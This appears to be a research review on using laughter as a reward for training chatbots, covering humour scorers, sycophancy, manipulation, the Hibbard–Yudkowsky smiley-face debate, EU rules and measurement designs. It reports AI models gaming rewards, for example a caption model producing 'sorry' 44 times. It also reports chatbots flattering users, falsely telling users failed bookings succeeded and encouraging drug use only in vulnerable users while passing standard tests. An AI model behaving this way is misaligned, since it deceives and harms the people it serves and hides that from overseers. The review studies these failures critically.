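The increase in predicted laughter was probably real, because two repeat evaluations with new conversations found humour gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, though both missed the target. It is harder to say why the last run did better than the one before, since Larson changed the filter, the training conversations and the number of adjustable parameters at the same time.

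No people judged whether the trained model was funnier. The same audience model scored humour in both training and evaluation, so reaching the target would have shown only that the trained model had learned to raise that model's scores. Missing the target doesn't show that models can't learn conversational humour, because the experiment tested one small model for 200 steps per run, with a reward that mostly compared very low predicted probabilities of laughter.

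### A second opinion from cartoon captions

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. People rate thousands of the entries, which gives researchers a direct measure of funniness that doesn't depend on laughter. Larson trained a scorer called Jestimator on these ratings. From a description of the cartoon and a caption, it learned to predict the caption's rank among the entries for that cartoon. It also worked on captions from contests outside its training data.

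Larson then gave Jestimator replies from the office chats, with the partner's message in place of the cartoon. Jestimator's scores correlated negatively with the audience model's predicted laughter, even when Larson compared only replies to the same type of remark, such as teasing or complaints.

Two weak measures of the same thing can disagree like this without either being useless. Suppose their correlations with real funniness are a and b, both positive. Their correlation with each other can be negative only if a² + b² is less than 1. Both could be 0.5, for example, but they couldn't both be above 0.71, so the result rules out both being good measures of funniness.

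The disagreement also doesn't show which scorer was better. In a small review, Larson preferred the audience model's choices more often, but this was one person reading repetitive office chat, and the comparison left out pairs where neither reply was funny. Jestimator was also trained to score captions, which have to make sense of a strange picture, but here it scored replies, which have to suit what someone just said.

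Larson's experiment didn't test whether Jestimator measured funniness and the audience model measured sociality. To test this, people would have to rate the same replies separately for funniness and warmth.

### Training on caption ratings

Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, used a scorer trained on the *New Yorker* ratings as a reward for writing captions, the same task people had rated. Given two captions for a new cartoon, the scorer picked the one people preferred about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

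Some of the scorer's mistakes involved jokes that depended on the picture. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", which treats the hunters as a skin complaint, but the scorer rated the vaguer "I prefer it to the spray." higher. It had also learned to give lower scores to captions containing an "@" sign, which often came before an author's name. When Lange removed the sign and the text after it, about 70% of those captions scored higher, although the jokes were no better.

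Lange first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate highly rated captions, then trained it further with rewards. Some versions used the caption scorer alone, and others combined it with a measure that favours surprising but relevant captions. When each training step was small, the model barely changed, and in repeated tests over 70% of its captions were identical to those it wrote before the reward training. When the steps were larger, it produced nonsense, including the word "sorry" repeated 44 times, which the scorer rated above real captions.

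Lange tried to fix the scorer by training it on nonsense labelled as unfunny. It still scored the repeated "sorry" above real captions, and it became worse at comparing captions written by people. When captions were instead rewarded just for reaching a minimum length, the reward rose quickly. The training program therefore seemed to work, and Lange blames the scorer's reward.

Human rankings support this. In an online study, 46 participants each ranked three captions for 20 cartoons. A highly rated human caption came first 66% of the time, the model's caption from before reward training 19%, and its caption from after 15%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the earlier model's caption 52% of the time, which is not a clear difference. The scorer had rated the trained models' captions higher than human ones about 60% of the time, but those human captions were a general sample rather than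 the best ones, which explains part of the gap.

### Other AI judges of humour

Many developers skip human ratings and ask a language model whether a joke is funny. In the blog post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a small Qwen model wrote jokes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, it gave high scores to classics, and Qwen kept repeating them. With a scoring guide that also included originality, Qwen wrote absurd jokes and added short "bonus jokes" at the end. The scores rose, but the post's author didn't find the jokes funny.

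A larger project suggests that laughter cues can cause problems during training as well as in deliberate probes. In *Jokegen*, Dantuluri trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using AI judges that checked jokes against a list of qualities. According to the released model's description, *jokegen2-1t-rl*, training included a special rule against signalling laughter because the model otherwise learns to add something like "lmao" to everything. Larson's model may have avoided this habit because the final version of its reward ignored the most obvious laughter cues.

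Models can also be rewarded for understanding humour. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) describes a model that learns to reason about cartoons, with rewards for using what is in the picture and for thinking in the style of a caption writer. The AI judge that scores style sees only the reasoning, not the correct caption, so the model can't earn those points just by giving the right answer. This could help with jokes like "Pachydermatologists", though explaining a joke well is a different skill from writing one.

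Predictions of what people find funny may be more useful for choosing jokes than for training a model to write them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system entered in SemEval-2026, a research competition in which people compared jokes written by AI systems. Several leading models wrote 50 candidates for each prompt, and a separate model, trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes, picked one. The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. We can't tell how much the choosing helped, because the competition didn't include a version that picked at random. But a system that chooses among 50 readable jokes is unlikely to keep giving the same answer, such as "sorry" 44 times.

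The choice of audience still matters. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained their predictor on Reddit votes, it was correct on 83% of new Reddit pairs but only 51–52% of pairs judged by two other groups, which is close to chance. A predictor trained on one of those groups' judgments was correct on 61% of pairs from each of the other two collections. Some preferences therefore carry over, but a model trained to amuse Reddit may not amuse other audiences.

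## Sycophancy and manipulation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to borrow against her house to open a café. The café would need 400 customers a day on a street where few people walk. She has worried for weeks, and she laughs with relief when she reads the reply. If the developer rewards laughter, training will make replies like that one more common. Whether that is good depends on why she felt relieved.

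### Three replies to a bad plan

A chatbot can be friendly and still tell the truth. It might joke that she has thought of everything except who will drink the coffee, then explain the problem with the street and add that she has found it before signing the loan. She laughs because the chatbot was kind about the bad news and she can still act on it.

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A sycophantic reply might joke that 400 customers is nothing and she should hire a bouncer for the queue. She laughs because she is no longer worried, and then borrows the money.

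Manipulation is changing a person's reactions or beliefs by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. The chatbot might tell her that people who try this lose their homes, let her panic, and then tell her she is the exception. The fright makes her relief stronger. It might also say that her husband, who has doubts, doesn't understand business, and that she should bring such questions to the chatbot in future.

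All three replies earn the same reward. Which of them training favours depends on how often each gets a laugh and how common it was to begin with. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the best possible result of training has a simple form:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp[ R(x, y) / β ]

Here R is the predicted chance of a laugh and β is the strength of the penalty. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works:

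| Reply | Chance of a laugh | Share before training | Share after, β = 0.1 | Share after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and honest | 20% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| Flattering | 35% | 9% | 27% | 27% |
| Frightening, then reassuring | 50% | 1% | 13% | 60% |

With the stronger penalty, most replies are still honest. Halving the penalty makes the worst reply, previously the rarest, the most common, although the developer never asked for it. If honest replies got the most laughs, the same formula would favour them. The danger depends on whether people react better to pleasing replies than to honest ones.

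### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

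OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the votes probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI doesn't report testing the update without the votes. We therefore can't say how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

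Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy directly. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A developer who trained a chatbot on laughs and then judged it by counting laughs would repeat this mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

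### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three controlled experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, comparing reactions to flattery with reactions to other responses.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Across a wider range of questions, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. These rates count only replies that took a clear side, which a typical model did less than a third of the time on general requests for advice.

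In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit's readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The imagined disputes produced larger differences, of 1.5 to 2 points in participants' ratings of being in the right.

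In the real conversations, people nevertheless rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the chatbot that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

However, the experiments compared flattery with a harsh alternative. According to the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer almost any reply to that. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We know participants preferred approval to condemnation, but not whether they would prefer it to tactful honesty, such as the friendly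 reply about the café. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts either, so some people who felt they were in the right may have been correct.

One of the experiments also separated friendliness from flattery by writing each reply in a warm, informal version and a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement did change their judgement, so a chatbot can apparently be friendly without misleading people in this way.

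### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth and sycophancy are harder to keep apart during training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

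The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives 10–30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests (4.9–8.6 points). The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief with the question, and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The woman with the café plan is in a similar position, since she is anxious and hopes to hear that her mistaken belief is right.

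Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the original models or better, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but a difference of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the damage.

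These results are compatible with the finding that a warm tone is harmless, because Cheng and colleagues kept the content of each reply the same and varied only its style. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on a warm style and found that the content changed too. They suspect this happens because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits from human writing.

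This evidence relates to laughter only indirectly. OpenAI used votes, Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings, and Ibrahim's team used no user reactions. But the small MIT chatbots trained on typed laughter became supportive and cheerful, and Meta's chatbot became bubbly when trained on hearts. If training on laughs makes a chatbot warmer, it could also make it less accurate, even if nobody laughs at a false answer. Each step has some support, but to show that they connect, an experiment would have to train a chatbot on laughs and then test its accuracy.

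Laughter might be a safer reward than votes in one respect, because people can laugh without agreeing. They often laugh when someone teases them about a foolish plan, though they might not give that reply a thumbs-up. Rewarding laughter would then leave more room for blunt honesty, provided it was funny. This advantage is less likely to apply to laughs of relief, which depend on making a worry go away.

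### Changing the person instead of the joke

A chatbot can get more laughs from the same joke if different people hear it or if the same people hear it in a different state.

The simplest way to raise the rate of laughter without being funnier is to have an audience that laughs easily. Suppose half a chatbot's users laugh at 40% of its jokes and the other half at 10%, for an average of 25%. If enough of the second group leave that the first makes up 80% of the users, the average rises to 34% although no joke has improved. A chatbot can't choose its users, but it can bore some of them until they leave, and its owner can advertise to people like those who stay. This distorts the measure without manipulating anybody, but it becomes manipulation if the chatbot learns to recognise and exploit people who are easy to please.

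A chatbot can also prime people, which means putting them in a state where they are likely to laugh. Comedy clubs do this openly with a warm-up act. A voice assistant might chuckle before the punchline, and the chatbot discussing the café might frighten its user so that it can reassure her. One way to tell harmless priming from manipulation is to ask whether it would still work, and whether the person would mind, if she knew about it. A comedy club's audience knows what the warm-up act is for, but the woman would probably be angry to learn that the chatbot had scared her on purpose.

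Building dependence takes longer than flattering someone, but it might also get a chatbot more laughs. People catch laughter more readily from those they know, so a user might laugh more with a chatbot that had become their closest confidant, especially if it discouraged other friendships. Training would directly reward isolating a user over six months if the developer added up laughs over the whole relationship, but not if the developer scored each reply only by the next message. A short-term reward can still produce dependence as a side effect, because flattery that pleases people today also makes them more inclined to come back.

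### An early test with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people for approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models.

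In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The chatbot urged people to take drugs and told them that failed bookings had gone through. This training included no examples of these tactics. The chatbot varied its replies at random, and users' votes reinforced those that were slightly more pleasing.

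Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from character descriptions suggesting they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

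Vulnerable people get little protection from being a small minority, because the chatbot can treat each kind of user differently. It can encourage the 2% without losing approval from the other 98%. A chatbot rewarded for laughter could likewise learn to joke honestly with a confident entrepreneur and to flatter an anxious one.

The safeguards they tried were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced lying with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. The trained chatbots also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change at all.

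The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this result is a reason not to be reassured if a chatbot trained on laughs says it was only trying to cheer someone up.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many people would do this, since the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. They also used small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried rewards over as many as ten turns, training was unstable and did no more harm than before.

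Evidence from real people has since supported the milder part of the result. OpenAI's sycophantic update, five months later, involved real users' votes. Cheng and colleagues then found that people with many different personalities and attitudes to AI preferred flattering replies, so developers shouldn't assume that only gullible users reward them. Neither source reports a chatbot singling out vulnerable people, but that would be hard to see in average ratings, because a chatbot that treats 98% of its users well will still score highly.

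### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

Rewarding machines for human happiness is an older idea than any of these chatbots. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed it in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) as a way to make very intelligent machines safe. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because a clever machine would look for loopholes, and wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

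Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he suggested modelling its values on a mother who cares about each of her children and helps whichever one needs it. He also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness and consider their health and wealth, rather than simply count smiles.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". If its smile recogniser accepted those pictures, the machine could earn reward from them much more easily than from making people happy.

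Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also objected that the criticism was out of date, because in 2004 he had proposed that machines should keep learning what happiness is, guided by whether people agreed with them.

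Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer wants. A superintelligence would easily see that a smiley differs from a face, but neither picture determines whether it should count as a smile. Suppose the training examples are photographs of smiling people, labelled positive, and of dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. These labels fit the rules "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" equally well, and a more intelligent machine has no more reason to choose the rule its designer intended. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version had the same flaw, and that the machine might make tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" instead of smileys.

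Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. Today's language models can easily distinguish a smiley from a happy person, and they classify many unfamiliar cases much as people would. But the contradiction he pointed to disappears if the recogniser and the machine it trains are separate, as a reward model and a chatbot usually are. Making the chatbot more capable doesn't make the reward model harder to fool. Lange's scorer, for example, rated nonsense above real cartoon captions. A good general language model would probably have avoided that mistake, but it is still unclear whether any scorer could avoid being fooled by a system much more capable than itself.

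In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky raised a problem that would remain even if the recogniser accepted exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. A much more powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, which the recogniser would correctly accept as real smiles on human faces.

Hibbard wanted machines to value happiness, and a forced grin isn't happiness, but he came to accept that a machine can also cause real happiness by bad means. By 2008 he had made "long-term life satisfaction" the goal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified. He still considered Yudkowsky's smiley-face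 argument wrong, and now also called it moot, but both men concluded that a machine rewarded for people's happiness has a reason to change the people.

The two problems need different remedies. A better laughter detector would not count the word "Haha!" in a chatbot's own reply. But the woman's laugh at the flattering reply is real, and so is her relief, so even a perfect detector would reward the reply. The problem is how the chatbot made her feel better. To catch it, a developer would need to know whether the reply was true or what happened to her afterwards.

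### Rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has rules on manipulation and on reading emotions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour when this is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date to begin enforcing them. From that date, the Commission can also enforce the requirement that companies with the most advanced models address the risk of harmful manipulation.

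A chatbot that manipulated someone into risking her house could fall under the first ban, which covers systems that distort behaviour even if this wasn't their objective. But unless the techniques are subliminal, they must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and lawyers could dispute whether that describes flattery a chatbot learned from a reward. Milder sycophancy probably causes too little harm to be banned. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm".

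The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Its introductory text lists amusement as one of these emotions but excludes detecting a smile unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A company in the EU therefore can't use webcams to measure how much a chatbot's jokes amuse its staff. The robot tutor that learned from preschool children's faces would probably also be illegal there today.

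Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The detailed duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The new date for biometric systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment kept the existing bans and added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes them as covering intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

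The duties in Article 50 were not postponed, and Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that they are now in force. Organisations using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, and chatbots must make clear that they are AI. The chatbot duty may do little against sycophancy. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a reply as less trustworthy when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but flattery influenced their judgement about as much in both cases.

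The rules on emotion recognition don't cover typed laughter or emoji, because the words and symbols people choose are not biometric data. These rules therefore don't stop a company from training a chatbot on its employees' typed laughter, although the company can't analyse recordings of their laughter to find out whether the chatbot amuses them.

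## Ways to separate funniness from its social setting

Researchers can't tell from a log of which replies got laughs how much each joke contributed to the laughter, because some jokes are told in livelier company than others. To find out, they have to tell every joke in the same mix of settings.

### Telling every joke in every setting

In a crossed design, every joke appears in every setting. People could hear the jokes in six conditions: alone, with strangers or with friends, each with or without audible laughter. Someone alone can hear recorded laughter, and friends sitting together can wear headphones that keep them from hearing each other. The recorded laugh must be the same for every joke, because a heartier laugh after the puns would bias the comparison in their favor.

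Nobody can hear the same joke for the first time in all six conditions, so researchers can divide the jokes into six sets and the participants into six groups. The first group hears set 1 alone in silence, set 2 alone with laughter, and so on. The second group hears set 2 alone in silence, and the rotation continues until every joke has appeared equally often in every condition. Researchers should also vary the order of the conditions, because people tire.

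The amount of laughter when one person hears one joke is then

laughter = average + joke effect + person effect + setting effect + interactions + noise

The joke effect is how much more laughter a joke gets than the average joke from the same people in the same settings. The person effect is how readily someone laughs, and the setting effect is how much laughter company adds regardless of the joke. Interactions cover the remaining patterns, such as one person loving puns, a shy person laughing only with friends, or an in-joke delighting friends but puzzling strangers. The design can't separate a person's taste for one joke from noise, because each person hears that joke only once.

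The third experiment by Mitschke and colleagues comes close to this. The researchers varied which jokes came before a laughing face and which came before a neutral one, and their statistical model included a separate effect for each joke and each person. But everyone listened alone. Addyman and colleagues did vary the company, but all the children saw the first video in the first session and the third in the last. This matters little for studying the effect of company, but it would make a ranking of the videos unreliable, because the children may have changed as they got used to the sessions.

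### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a chatbot tells a pun and a dry joke 1,000 times each. The pun happens to come up mostly in group chats between friends, and the dry joke mostly with people on their own. These invented figures show how many got a laugh:

| | Pun | Dry joke |
|---|---|---|
| Users alone | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Users with friends | 400 of 800 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
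| All users | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The pun's laughter rate is 14 percentage points higher overall, but the dry joke's is 10 points higher both with and without friends present. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Friends add 40 points to either joke's rate, and they were present 80% of the time for the pun and 20% for the dry joke. That 60-point difference raises the pun's overall rate by 24 points relative to the dry joke's (0.6 × 40), which more than offsets its 10-point deficit.

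In the equation, the average with both settings weighted equally is 35%. The joke effects are −5 for the pun and +5 for the dry joke, and the setting effects are −20 alone and +20 with friends. The pun among friends therefore gets 35 − 5 + 20 = 50%.

These figures contain no interaction between joke and setting. If 70% of friends laughed at the pun, it would be the better joke among friends but the worse one for people alone, and an average of the two settings wouldn't show which joke is better in either. The designer should then use the ranking from the setting where people will hear the jokes.

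Whether company and funniness interact can also depend on the scale. In the Vienna experiment, company added more seconds of laughter when the material was funny, but the proportional increase was far larger when the material was neutral. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

A developer can approximate the crossed design in a working chatbot by randomly choosing between two jokes at the same point in a conversation. Random choice balances who the user is with, the user's mood and everything said earlier, even if the developer knows nothing about them. The delivery could still differ between the jokes, so the developer would need a warm and a plain version of each. This proposal hasn't been tested as a method for training on laughter.

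### Funny to whom

The joke itself may have only a small effect on how funny people find it. *The relative importance of joke and audience characteristics* (2022) found that differences in funniness ratings came mostly from the match between a joke and the person rating it. According to *Why do people laugh?*, a summary of the same research, the quality of the joke was the least informative factor.

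In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, Rosenbusch and Visser (2023) asked 5,473 people to rate ten jokes and funny images each. Their model predicted ratings almost as well as theoretically possible, but only with either the person's earlier ratings or answers to very specific questions, such as whether they liked pictures of cute animals. Personality and demographic data barely improved its predictions.

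If laughter follows the same pattern, a chatbot trained only on the joke effect (how funny each joke is on average across people) would learn jokes that most people find passable. Designers who want to remove the influence of company should therefore keep the interaction between joke and person, which is individual taste. The joke effect also depends on which jokes researchers include. A chatbot's failed jokes may be far worse than any in a published collection, and joke quality would then matter more.

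### Baselines and private reactions

Subtracting a person's average from each of their reactions removes differences in how often people laugh. Suppose Ana laughs at 60% of a chatbot's replies and Ben at 5%. A laugh from Ana scores 0.40 and a laugh from Ben 0.95, while Ana's silence scores −0.60 and Ben's −0.05. A reaction therefore counts for more when it is unusual for that person. This method fits the finding by Reisenzein and colleagues that smiles follow amusement more closely within one person than between people.

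The method needs a history, which new users don't have, and it doesn't remove the effect of the setting. If Ben uses the chatbot with his flatmates on Fridays, Friday's replies will score well whether or not they are funny. A separate average for each setting would solve this, but the developer would have to know who was in the room. Mitschke's team also subtracted a much shorter baseline, the activity in a person's smiling muscles during the half second before the punchline. This removes any smile left over from earlier, along with any amusement the set-up has already caused.

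Collecting reactions only from people who are alone removes contagion and most of the pressure to be polite, but it also yields far fewer laughs. At the rates Addyman's team recorded, 1,000 laughs would take about 1,100 viewings by children on their own but only about 130 by children in pairs. Written jokes reduce laughter further. Martin, Sadler and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring responses to humor*, presented a British comedy programme as video, audio or a script, and the script drew the least laughter and smiling.

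Privacy is also hard to preserve while recording someone. In the same experiment, a visible camera inhibited laughter and lowered enjoyment, but not amusement, even though participants didn't find it obtrusive. A hidden camera would avoid the problem but be unacceptable in a product. Even the preschool children who watched alone had two researchers just outside the screen, and some of the children smiled and tried to catch a researcher's eye. A chatbot user may also experience the chatbot itself as company.

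### Asking people, now or later

If developers ask people to rate how funny something was, they don't have to count a nervous laugh or a laugh of agreement as amusement. But ratings also depend on people's rating habits. In *Humor appreciation in children* (1989), children aged 10 to 14 rated a set of cartoons that included some with no joke. Ratings of these control cartoons showed that some children, especially younger ones and girls, rated everything generously. Their smiles and laughter showed less of this habit. Developers could likewise mix plain remarks into a test and measure how much higher each person rates the jokes, though people would then have to rate material that isn't funny.

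Testers should rate jokes alone, because hearing other people laugh can raise their ratings. Tastes vary so much that each joke also needs several raters. *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations* describes a study in which eight people rated 477 funny ideas from participants. The researchers typed out the ideas and sorted them alphabetically, which hid who had written each one. Reliability between the raters was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This procedure removes nearly all the social setting, but also the timing and delivery that some jokes depend on.

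Asking people the next day whether a joke was funny lets the mood of the moment pass, as it did for the man who retold his date's story and found it wasn't funny. But few people will answer, and those who do will have forgotten many small jokes that were good. Later judgements are therefore more useful for interpreting laughs than for replacing them.

A method for this comes from research on social media. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses everything a user does to estimate the probability that they value a tweet, which can't be observed directly. The method needs one "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning is assumed. Milli and colleagues chose clicks on "See less often", assuming that people who click it almost never value the tweet. Using data from millions of users, they estimated that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and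 a reply stronger than a click.

For laughter, a developer could ask a random sample of users the next day whether a joke was funny. Suppose 60% of those who typed "haha" while alone say yes, compared with 40% of those who typed it in a group chat and 30% of those who were alone and typed nothing. The developer would then set the rewards at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 1, 1 and 0, so a "haha" in a group chat would count for only slightly more than silence from someone alone. These shares will change as training changes the jokes, so the developer would have to keep asking. The question also determines what the reward measures, because "Was it funny?" and "Did you enjoy it?" would produce different numbers. Milli and colleagues tested their method on tweets, not laughter.

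### Weighted sums and constraints

None of these corrections stops a chatbot from getting a laugh with a funny but false answer. Developers usually balance competing aims by adding up weighted scores. They could instead set a constraint, counting laughter only if the reply is helpful and accurate enough.

Imagine a pupil who has added two fractions wrongly. One reply explains the mistake with a mild joke. Another says fractions hate everyone and the answer is near enough. With accuracy and laughter weighted equally, and an accuracy threshold of 0.7 for laughter to count, the invented scores are:

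| Reply | Accuracy | Chance of a laugh | Weighted sum | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the mistake | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "Near enough" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The weighted sum lets laughs make up for the error. Cutting the weight on laughter to 0.3 would give the honest reply the higher score here, but changing a weight doesn't always affect training as designers expect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and within a length limit. Keeping answers short was much easier, and the models learned it within about 100 steps while their accuracy fell. In one model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers ran over the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

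The researchers then rewarded short answers only when they were correct. With their own training method, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On an easier set, accuracy stayed at 93.9%. A laughter reward could behave like a length reward if a warm tone is easier to learn than a correct explanation, but the researchers did not test this. Han's team at Meta proposed a similar constraint for hearts but did not test it.

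Liu and colleagues also rescale each reward separately before adding them, which could be risky for something as rare as laughter. If only one reply in a group of 16 gets a laugh, it scores 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average for laughter, while a correct reply scores only 1 standard deviation above the average for accuracy if half the replies are correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts at a similar method and concludes that secondary rewards should depend on correctness first, though one of the four attempts included such a condition and still failed.

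Some methods constrain the average instead of each reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness while limiting average harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) sets out a common way to train under such a limit, in which the program puts more weight on a requirement when the system misses it and less when the system meets it. The constraint is then a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

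A chatbot that misled only its few most vulnerable users could still meet a limit on average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that require high confidence that the limit holds, or compare the full distribution of harm instead of its average. For laughter, applying a threshold to each reply is simpler and safer.

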